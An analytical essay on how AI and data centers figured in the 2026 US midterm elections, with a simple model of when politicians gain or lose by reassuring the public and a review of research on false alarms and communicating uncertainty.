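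Each kind of question has a bias. Rating questions exaggerate how much people care about an issue, because respondents can call any number of issues important, and someone who has just seen weeks of advertisements about data centers may feel that she ought to call them important. Questions that allow one answer miss issues that come second or third for nearly everyone. Respondents must also choose between overlapping answers. Reason argues that voters dislike data centers mainly because they expect higher electricity prices, so a voter who blames a data center for her bill may well choose "cost of living".

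A more serious flaw is that both questions measure what mattered to people, while estimating the reassurance penalty requires knowing how many would have voted differently. If the 1 percent who named AI had all switched from Republicans to Democrats because of it, the margin would have changed by two points, enough to decide a close race but not to produce a landslide. At 3 percent, the change would be six points. In reality, many of those voters would have supported Democrats anyway, while some people who named another issue may have switched partly because of AI.

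Voters can call data centers an important issue and still vote for the party that favors them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes another exit poll, conducted by the firm Hart Research and publicized by the climate group Climate Power, in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas. The poll can't show that data centers won Democrats votes, because people who have just voted for a party tend to say they trust it on most things.

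### Prices, war and the national swing

Republicans could have expected the usual midterm losses even without AI, and Trump was unpopular. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the Platformer columnist Casey Newton thought voters were mainly punishing Republicans for high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, with the administration's enthusiasm for AI as a further cause. Newton often writes about the harm that technology companies do, so he might have been expected to put AI first.

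To find the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare candidates who faced the same national mood. *Newsweek* tried something like this, using its earlier ratings of every member of Congress on a scale from AI skeptic to AI booster. Its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose were boosters.

This comparison lacks the most important number, the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If three-quarters of all House Republicans were boosters and this made no difference to voters, a random group of fifteen would still contain 13 or more boosters about one time in four. *Newsweek*'s claim that boosters were the most likely to lose may be right, but its figures don't establish it.

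However, the only published comparison of advertising with results seems to be a post on X. Reason reports its finding, without figures, that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The magazine, which supports data centers but says they hurt Trump's party, suggests this happened because Republican candidates had also turned against data centers. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try a new message, in which case they would have done worse than other Democrats even if the message helped them.

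A better study would compare the four House districts that Tomorrow Together targeted with similar districts where the Republican had also voted for the budget bill but nobody ran advertisements about it. Such districts shouldn't be hard to find, because almost every House Republican voted for the bill. If the Republican share fell by nine points in the targeted districts and by eight in the others, the advertisements might have reduced it by about one point. With only four targeted districts, even this estimate would be very imprecise, and nobody appears to have published one.

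That study would measure the effect of attacks over preemption. To find out whether dismissing AI risk lost candidates votes, researchers would have to compare Republican candidates who repeated Trump's dismissals with those who kept quiet. The first group probably also followed him on other issues, so the effect of the dismissals would be hard to isolate.

### Two governors who changed their minds

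Governor Abbott grew more skeptical of data centers before the election and was calling for restrictions by late October, but he still lost. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, won another term. Otterbein and Thompson recount that he declared in 2025 that his state was "all in on AI", then began calling for new guardrails in 2026.

Two politicians made a similar change and had opposite results, so neither case is a good guide to whether changing course works. The obvious difference between them is their party. Democrats also won many of the other state offices in Texas, which suggests that Abbott's problem went beyond data centers. His late change of position may still have saved him some votes, or it may have drawn attention to his earlier enthusiasm. Stefan Mappus's sudden support for closing reactors in Germany may have had that second effect.

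Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, took both governors' shifts as a sign of growing public resistance, although he told Mills he hadn't seen their private polling. His interpretation seems right, because politicians with expensive pollsters had decided that enthusiasm for data centers was a liability. Candidates in 2028 will notice this whether or not it changed any result in 2026.

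### Was it anger about AI safety?

Most of the anger was about things people could see or pay for. In the University of Massachusetts survey, 28 percent of people asked to explain their views on local data centers in their own words mentioned harm to the environment, such as the loss of local water, and 15 percent mentioned their quality of life, including noise. People can object to data centers for these reasons without fearing that AI will escape human control.

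Some objections were less practical. People in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" and complained that nobody works in them, and some wondered whether the centers would be used for surveillance. When he explained that data centers run services such as Netflix, participants replied that those services already worked fine. In Michigan, young union members told Mamo they were afraid for the careers they had just begun. He thought voters were angry less about any one thing AI had done than about a world that seemed to be changing too fast for them to control. For some voters, then, data centers may have been a convenient target for a broader worry about AI.

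Even so, the parties' records gave voters little reason to choose between them on AI safety. Newsweek found that the average positions of Republicans and Democrats in Congress were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They differed clearly only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 on Newsweek's five-point scale and Democrats 1.97. Voters who feared losing control of AI could find allies in both parties, unless they judged Republicans mainly by what Trump had said.

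Trump said that data centers would bring jobs. Reason calls him perhaps the only national politician who still spoke well of them, and argues that voters punished him and his party for it. This is the most plausible way his optimism about AI could have cost Republicans votes. But he was promising benefits, and people who never believed him or never wanted the data centers had no reason to feel deceived. Any lost votes would be a backlash against an unpopular policy rather than against a failed reassurance.

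Blocking state AI laws is closer to the question of safety, so Tomorrow Together's polling is relevant here. It found that voters in the four districts trusted Democrats over Republicans to hold AI executives accountable by seven to ten points. That suggests an opening for a campaign about neglected risks, but it doesn't show that dismissing those risks created the opening, because Democrats could have had the same advantage against Republicans who said nothing.

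### How each side read the result

Groups that want more AI regulation mostly claimed victory. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, told Curi that the country had seen "an AI earthquake" and that voters wanted rules for AI and data centers. The Future of Life Institute, which warns of extreme risks from AI, called its statement *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026). Both organizations would benefit if Congress believed that AI affects how people vote.

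Other people who worry about AI were more careful, and are more believable because they argued against their own interest. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, say it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

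The industry's supporters treated the result as a temporary setback. Leading the Future, which had just over $20 million left, promised to keep spending and said 2028 would show who really cared. Elon Musk, who had spent nearly half a billion dollars on the elections, joked that data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing right now".

*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, treats AI's role in the campaign, its role in voters' decisions and the election's effect on policy separately. The distinction is useful because AI could have mattered a great deal to policy even if it changed very few votes.

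Hashim predicts that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill requiring testing of the most powerful models, and that Trump may sign it. When he wrote this, he thought Democrats might reach 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 they need to overcome a filibuster. With 54, they need six Republicans. His forecast depends on Trump, who was still calling AI's risks exaggerated after the election, so I would treat it as a hopeful guess. But a strong law is clearly more likely under the new Congress than under the old one, and if one passes, voters who chose Democrats because of grocery prices will have helped.

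### Positioning for 2028

Several possible presidential candidates have already moved toward the skeptical side. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, whom Curi describes as a 2028 contender, won re-election easily. In his victory speech, he attacked technology executives who "dig bunkers for themselves" while warning that their own products could cause human extinction. He used their warnings to make them look selfish, and he didn't have to say whether the warnings were true. That message could last, since it will work whether AI becomes more dangerous or only makes its owners richer.

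Shapiro, another possible candidate, will have to explain "all in on AI" to Democratic primary voters. The phrase contains no promise of safety, so an accident wouldn't directly contradict it, but opponents could still put it in an advertisement. A rival could portray Governor Gavin Newsom of California as a friend of the state's technology leaders, because he and many of them opposed a state tax on billionaires' wealth. The measure appeared headed for defeat on the morning after the election, so hostility to rich technology executives has limits even in a very Democratic state.

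Vice President Vance, the most obvious Republican candidate, had said in September that AI obviously carried risks, which left him less open than Trump to the charge of dismissing them. If a serious harm comes before 2028, he can cite that remark, although his opponents will bring up the administration he served in.

Candidates also have reason to be careful because of where the data center backlash is happening. Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania have decided recent presidential elections, and all three were among the states where campaigns spent most on data center advertisements. Pennsylvania has 16 data centers in operation and 273 planned, according to figures in Otterbein and Thompson. If companies build even half of them, many more voters will live near one by the next election.

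Tech Oversight warns that Democrats would anger their base and lose votes in 2028 if they returned to Silicon Valley fundraisers and light regulation. A politician who campaigned against AI companies and then did nothing would have broken a promise rather than reassured the public, but voters could feel similarly betrayed.

### Elections in other countries

Outside the United States, candidates in national elections have mostly presented AI as a source of growth. In South Korea's presidential election of June 2025, the winner, Lee Jae-myung, promised 100 trillion won of investment in AI. In Japan, the AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded Team Mirai, a party that proposed using technology to improve politics, and won a seat in the upper house two months later. Neither result shows that voters were indifferent to AI's risks, since both campaigns covered many other issues. But no national leader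 outside the United States has clearly lost an election for dismissing those risks.

The nearest foreign parallel to the American ballot measures was a local election in the Netherlands, held before ChatGPT was released. In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a small town, approved a huge data center for Meta. At the municipal elections three months later, a local party that opposed the project became the largest on the council, and Meta later dropped its plans. As in America in 2026, voters had a specific building to object to and a simple way to stop it.

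## When does reassurance pay, and what can a politician say instead?

Candidates preparing for 2028 have to decide what to say about AI without knowing whether a serious accident will happen first. A simple model shows how the choice depends on the chance of an accident and on how soon people vote. The model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured any of its numbers.

### A simple model

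Let p be the chance that a visible harm happens before the next vote. If no harm happens, a politician who reassured the public ends up g points ahead of where she would have been if she had stayed silent. If a harm does happen, she loses b more points than she would have if she had stayed silent, and this extra loss is the reassurance penalty.

On average, reassuring the public changes her support by

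(1 − p) × g − p × b.

This is positive when g is greater than p × (g + b), so reassurance beats silence only if

p < g ÷ (g + b).

Suppose that reassurance gains a politician one point if no visible harm follows and loses her four if one does. She then gains on average only if the chance of harm is below 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 percent. Suppose also that each year brings an 8 percent chance of a visible harm. Over two years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 percent, and reassurance gains her 0.23 points on average. Over four years, the chance is about 28 percent, and the same statement loses her 0.42 points on average. She breaks even at about two years and eight months.

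On these numbers, saying that AI is safe helps a new member of the House, who faces voters again in two years, but hurts a new president or senator, who serves a longer term. Just before an election, any politician is strongly tempted to say it. Trump called AI risk a hoax seven weeks before the midterms, when the chance of a new harm before the vote would have been about 1 percent. The Constitution bars him from a third term, so if a harm comes later, his party's next candidate may bear the penalty instead.

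The result depends heavily on b, the penalty for a failed reassurance. If that penalty is only one point, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and if it is zero, reassurance always benefits the politician. The elections after BSE, Fukushima and Covid-19 are consistent with a penalty of a few points but don't establish one.

### What the model leaves out

The gain from reassurance, g, may be zero or negative, because most Americans were worried about AI by the autumn of 2026, and soothing worried people can immediately alarm or annoy them. Reassurance would then never win votes, although it may still please donors in the AI industry.

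If loyal partisans ignore what a politician says about AI, g and b shrink in the same proportion and the threshold stays at 20 percent. If they like hearing the reassurance and then excuse it when it proves wrong, only b shrinks. With b at two points instead of four, the threshold rises to 33 percent, and a politician with such forgiving supporters can expect a net gain from reassurance even over four years.

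The model also treats the chance of harm as fixed, but reassurance may raise it by discouraging precautions, as it seems to have done in Japan before Fukushima. Suppose a governor's reassurance raises the yearly chance of harm from 8 to 12 percent. Over two years, p rises to about 23 percent, and she now loses 0.13 points on average instead of gaining 0.23. If she would also lose seven points after any harm, whatever she had said beforehand, she loses another half a point on average from the added risk. The model leaves out the much larger losses of the people hurt in the extra accidents.

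Courts, as well as voters, can punish a failed reassurance. In March 2009, during a series of small earthquakes near the Italian city of L'Aquila, a senior civil protection official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said on television that there was no danger and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Within a week, a large earthquake killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted him and six scientific experts of manslaughter. An appeals court later cleared the experts and shortened his sentence, but upheld his conviction, partly because some of the victims had stayed indoors after hearing that they were safe. Small earthquakes seldom lead to a large one, so his reassurance was a good bet under the model.

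### The case against warning

A politician who warns people instead of reassuring them also takes a risk, because when accidents are rare, most warnings are not followed by one. With an 8 percent yearly chance of harm, a governor who warns every January that a serious AI accident could happen that year has a 72 percent chance of seeing none in four years. Many voters will then decide that she was raising false alarms, even though she only said that an accident could happen.

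The American government gave a false alarm of this kind in 1976. After a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people had the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. The government stopped the program in December because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare paralyzing illness in about one recipient in 100,000. The vaccine hurt more people than the flu did, and officials looked foolish even though they had relied on honest scientific advice. Ford had already lost the November election, mostly for other reasons, but the head of the federal disease control agency lost his job over the affair.

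False alarms also deprive people of the benefits of whatever they give up. Germany's closure of its reactors, for example, led to deaths from coal smoke. If a scare makes a hospital drop an AI program that spots heart attacks, some patients will die as a result, though nobody will be able to identify them.

Even a good warning can look like a false alarm, since voters give little credit for preventing a harm they never saw. A politician who cares only about votes might reasonably decide to say nothing about AI.

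The experiments on nuclear managers tested reactions to only one event at a time. Most research on the effects of many false alarms has looked at weather warnings.

### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings were false alarms in the years before 2015, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* by Trainor, Nagele and colleagues. If false alarms make people stop listening, the effect should appear in how people respond to tornado warnings.

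Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States by the share of tornado warnings that were false alarms between 1986 and 2004. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between areas, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people than a similar tornado elsewhere. But the study also found that earlier warnings save lives, to about the same degree. The weather service couldn't reduce deaths just by warning less often, because it would then miss more tornadoes or warn people later.

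Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but didn't observe what people did when they heard a warning. Trainor and colleagues asked people soon after severe storms, and found those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or protected their property. But these people didn't think false alarms were more common where they lived. When respondents rated the frequency of false alarms from one to ten, 65 percent chose one or two. If people ignored warnings because they had noticed the false ones, those in counties with more false alarms should have given higher ratings. Something else about those counties may explain the difference, and Trainor and colleagues advise caution. They also list earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found no such effect.

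Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of comparing different places. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, and reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. The experiment had 354 participants and found a moderate cry-wolf effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

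*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes an online experiment in Britain that also tested missed alarms, which are closer to a failed reassurance. Participants could pay for protection against extreme weather in each of ten seasons. Those who had experienced many false alarms paid less when warned, while those who had experienced many missed alarms paid more whether or not they were warned. Both effects were small compared with the effect of the forecast probability. If voters react the same way, a failed reassurance about AI could cause the kind of backlash the speaker wanted to avoid, with voters wanting strict precautions even against small risks.

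False alarms and failures to warn both seem to damage trust. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought tornado warnings were less accurate trusted the National Weather Service less and said they would be less likely to act on its next warning. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that repeated false alarms make people less willing to respond, while a missed eruption can severely damage trust in the responsible institution.

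The danger of crying wolf seems real but modest, and stating the odds reduces it. But the comparison with AI is loose. People under a tornado warning have to get to the basement within minutes, while a politician who warns about AI usually asks them only to support a law. People will tolerate more false alarms if responding takes little effort. Forecasters can also check their probabilities against thousands of past storms. Nobody has a similar record of AI catastrophes, so a politician who says the risk is 10 percent is repeating someone's judgment, and she should make that clear.

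### Did the industry's warnings cause the backlash?

AI executives have been warning about their own products for years, and some people in the industry blame them for the public's hostility. In early 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world, and said they were scaring off investment that would make AI safer. This argument is serious, because a voter who hears from the man selling a product that it might kill her can turn against it without an accident. The executives also kept building, so people who believed the warnings had good reason to be angry with them. Senator Ossoff used this contrast in his victory speech, with its line about bunkers.

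Some evidence supports the argument, since the headlines about catastrophe in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did make people more worried about it.

But worry about extinction does little to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about extinction had the least potential to mobilize people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most. The researchers also note that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the open letters of 2023, while searches about AI regulation rose in August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants campaigners to talk about everyday harms, so the result favors their employer's position. Still, extinction also came last in the British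 trial.

Warnings about extinction therefore probably raised concern without causing much of the backlash. Warnings about jobs are more likely to have caused it. In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Such a prediction concerns readers' own lives, and it gives anyone who then loses a job someone to blame. No published study appears to have tested whether these predictions turned people against AI. Their effect would also be hard to separate from that of the layoffs and hiring freezes people could see for themselves.

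Silence would also have been risky for the companies. If OpenAI had never mentioned that its models might escape control, the public would have learned of the danger from the attack on Hugging Face and asked what else the company knew.

### Admitting the drawbacks

A politician can also tell people plainly what is good and bad about a technology. Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested this approach in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021) with more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Some participants read specific good news about a hypothetical vaccine, some read specific bad news, such as that it was less effective than a flu vaccine, and others read vague reassurances, such as that its side effects were "acceptable".

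The bad news made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it lowered trust and made conspiracy theories more appealing.

Candor therefore has an immediate downside. A governor who lists the weaknesses of an AI program should expect fewer people to want it in their hospital, and if the program is good, some patients will be worse off as a result. In return, she gains trust that she can use later. Health officials need that trust for years, but a politician who mainly wants to get a popular project built before the next election might prefer to reassure the public.

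A balanced message may lose a politician less trust than one that dwells on the bad news. In a British trial from April 2021, described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers rewrote persuasive messages about Covid vaccination to set out the vaccine's benefits, risks and uncertainties instead. People found the balanced version as trustworthy as the persuasive one, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. A politician most needs to reach people like these, since her supporters will probably believe her anyway.

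*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* offers weaker evidence, from a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid vaccines. Almost 35 percent said that what scientists and politicians told them about Covid had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Of these, 91 percent complained that the communication was hard to understand, and 61 percent that it left out important information. People who already distrust officials will naturally blame them, so the survey can't show what caused their skepticism. Still, the complaint that communication was hard to understand was the more common one, which gives politicians reason to be wary of long lists of caveats.

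### Stating the uncertainty

Many officials fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read a short news report that gave a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows how much each kind of uncertainty lowered trust, in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

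| | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range hardly reduced trust in the source, while vague words reduced it noticeably more. People's views on immigration didn't change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures, which is encouraging for anyone who has to talk about a divisive subject. The researchers then surveyed 1,531 readers of an unemployment article on the BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the headline rate of 3.9% had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with Covid statistics and 10,519 people.

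The speakers in these studies were mostly statisticians and civil servants, and none of the figures later turned out to be wrong. Two British experiments on vaccines did include bad news.

Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, told 2,165 adults in December 2020 how effective or how safe a hypothetical vaccine was, with or without a range. Later in the survey, participants learned that the true figure was at the bad end of that range. Giving the range at the start had almost no downside. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to have the vaccine than people who had seen a single figure. For safety, the benefit was smaller and not quite statistically significant. This limits the study's relevance to AI, because public reassurance about AI is mostly about safety. The study also didn't measure trust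 in the speaker.

For *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half heard that it was 60 percent effective and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. The others heard that it was between 50 and 70 percent effective, that there might be things nobody knew yet, and that the government might be able to lift restrictions. Everyone then read that the vaccine was really about 40 percent effective.

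Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally, so sounding certain had not gained her any trust. Afterwards both groups trusted her less, but the drop was 0.34 standard deviations larger in the group that had heard the certain announcement. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had heard the uncertain announcement would trust her more about 60 percent of the time. The uncertain announcement helped even though it was also wrong, since 40 percent is below the range it gave.

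This is probably the best experimental evidence that a confident statement does extra damage when it turns out to be wrong. But it doesn't measure the reassurance penalty, because no participant heard a representative who said nothing about effectiveness. The two announcements also differed in several ways, so it's unclear whether the range, the explanation or the more careful promise about restrictions helped most. And the bad news came minutes after the announcement, while everyone still remembered it.

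Batteux and colleagues also review research from other fields, with mixed results. After financial forecasts turned out wrong, investors had less trust in forecasters who had not acknowledged uncertainty, but kept their money in the investment. If voters are similar, a failed reassurance about AI would hurt the politician more than the technology. In a study of geological forecasts, by contrast, whether the forecaster had sounded certain made no detectable difference.

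Hedging does harm when the facts are settled. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website from saying that vaccines don't cause autism to saying that a link could not be ruled out. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans in which some read the old version and others the new one. Those who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to have them and trusted the agency less. Politicians should therefore sometimes be categorical, as officials rightly were in 2020 when they said that 5G phone masts don't spread the coronavirus. But very few claims about what advanced AI systems will do are as well established.

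### Two statements about AI

Suppose that utilities in a governor's state have started using AI to help balance the electricity grid, and a reporter asks whether it could cause a blackout. She could give a categorical reassurance:

> "AI is not going to black out this state. Our grid is safe, and the people telling you otherwise are trying to scare you."

Or she could give a conditional one:

> "In nine months of trials, our operators caught every mistake the program made. Nobody has tested it in an ice storm, so during storms the operators will run the grid themselves. If it ever causes a blackout, we'll switch it off that day and publish what went wrong within a month."

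Suppose the program misreads a sensor on a hot afternoon and cuts off power to 200,000 homes for six hours. If the governor gave the categorical answer, her opponent can play it over pictures of a dark hospital. She has to admit she was wrong or blame the utility, and the critics she insulted will be on the evening news. If she gave the conditional answer, what she said about the trials is still true, and she has already told people what she will do next. She will lose votes because of the blackout, but she can respond without contradicting herself.

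Her opponent can still attack her effectively by saying that she knew the program made mistakes and left it running. A governor who had said nothing could at least claim that nobody had warned her. Admitting uncertainty creates a record that she knew about the danger, so it protects her only if she can show that she took the danger seriously.

If two years pass without a blackout, the categorical answer looks better. It was short and confident, and it turned out to be true. The conditional answer gave her opponent a clip of her saying "nobody has tested it", and the utilities may complain that she frightened their customers. But the two years would probably have been quiet even if the program was unsafe, so they don't show that the categorical answer was wise.

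Suppose, as rough numbers for the model, that a politician who gives the conditional answer gains only 0.7 points if nothing goes wrong but loses only 1.5 if something does.

| Answer | No harm | Harm | Average over two years | Average over four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Categorical | +1.0 | −4.0 | +0.23 | −0.42 |
| Conditional | +0.7 | −1.5 | +0.36 | +0.08 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

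With these invented figures, the categorical answer is better only if the election is less than about sixteen months away. If the conditional answer gains just as much at first, as the experiment by Batteux and colleagues suggests it might, then the conditional answer is better no matter how soon the election is.

The political risk of a reassurance also depends on how much it covers. Suppose a politician reassures the public only about the electric grid, and a hacker then uses AI to steal the state's tax records. The theft doesn't contradict her. It would have if she had said that AI is safe, even if she was only thinking about electricity. A politician who wants to be firm can reduce her risk by being firm about one system she understands.

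### Words without precautions

Suppose the governor gives the conditional answer, but the operators never take over during storms because nobody trained them to. Her answer may help until the first ice storm. If a blackout follows, she will have named the danger and promised a precaution without providing it, which is probably worse than having said nothing. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, though in Eiser and White's research good safety policies raised trust more than good events did.

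A precaution that nobody hears about can prevent a blackout without winning any votes. The governor could describe it when she announces the program, and invite reporters to watch the operators practice switching the AI system off. A drill is easier to film than a safety report, and it also shows whether the off switch works.

Her promise to switch the program off is itself categorical, and it concerns something she controls. She should make it only if the utilities can run the grid without the program and she has the legal power to order them to. Otherwise, she could break two promises on the day of the blackout.

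By mid-October 2026 the Trump administration could have made a fairly good conditional statement about AI based on what it was already doing. It could have said that companies could let the government examine their most capable models before release, that officials still knew too little about models used only inside the companies, and that a task force would propose what to do by mid-February. The one obvious gap would have been that officials couldn't say what would happen if a company refused to show its models, because doing so was voluntary.
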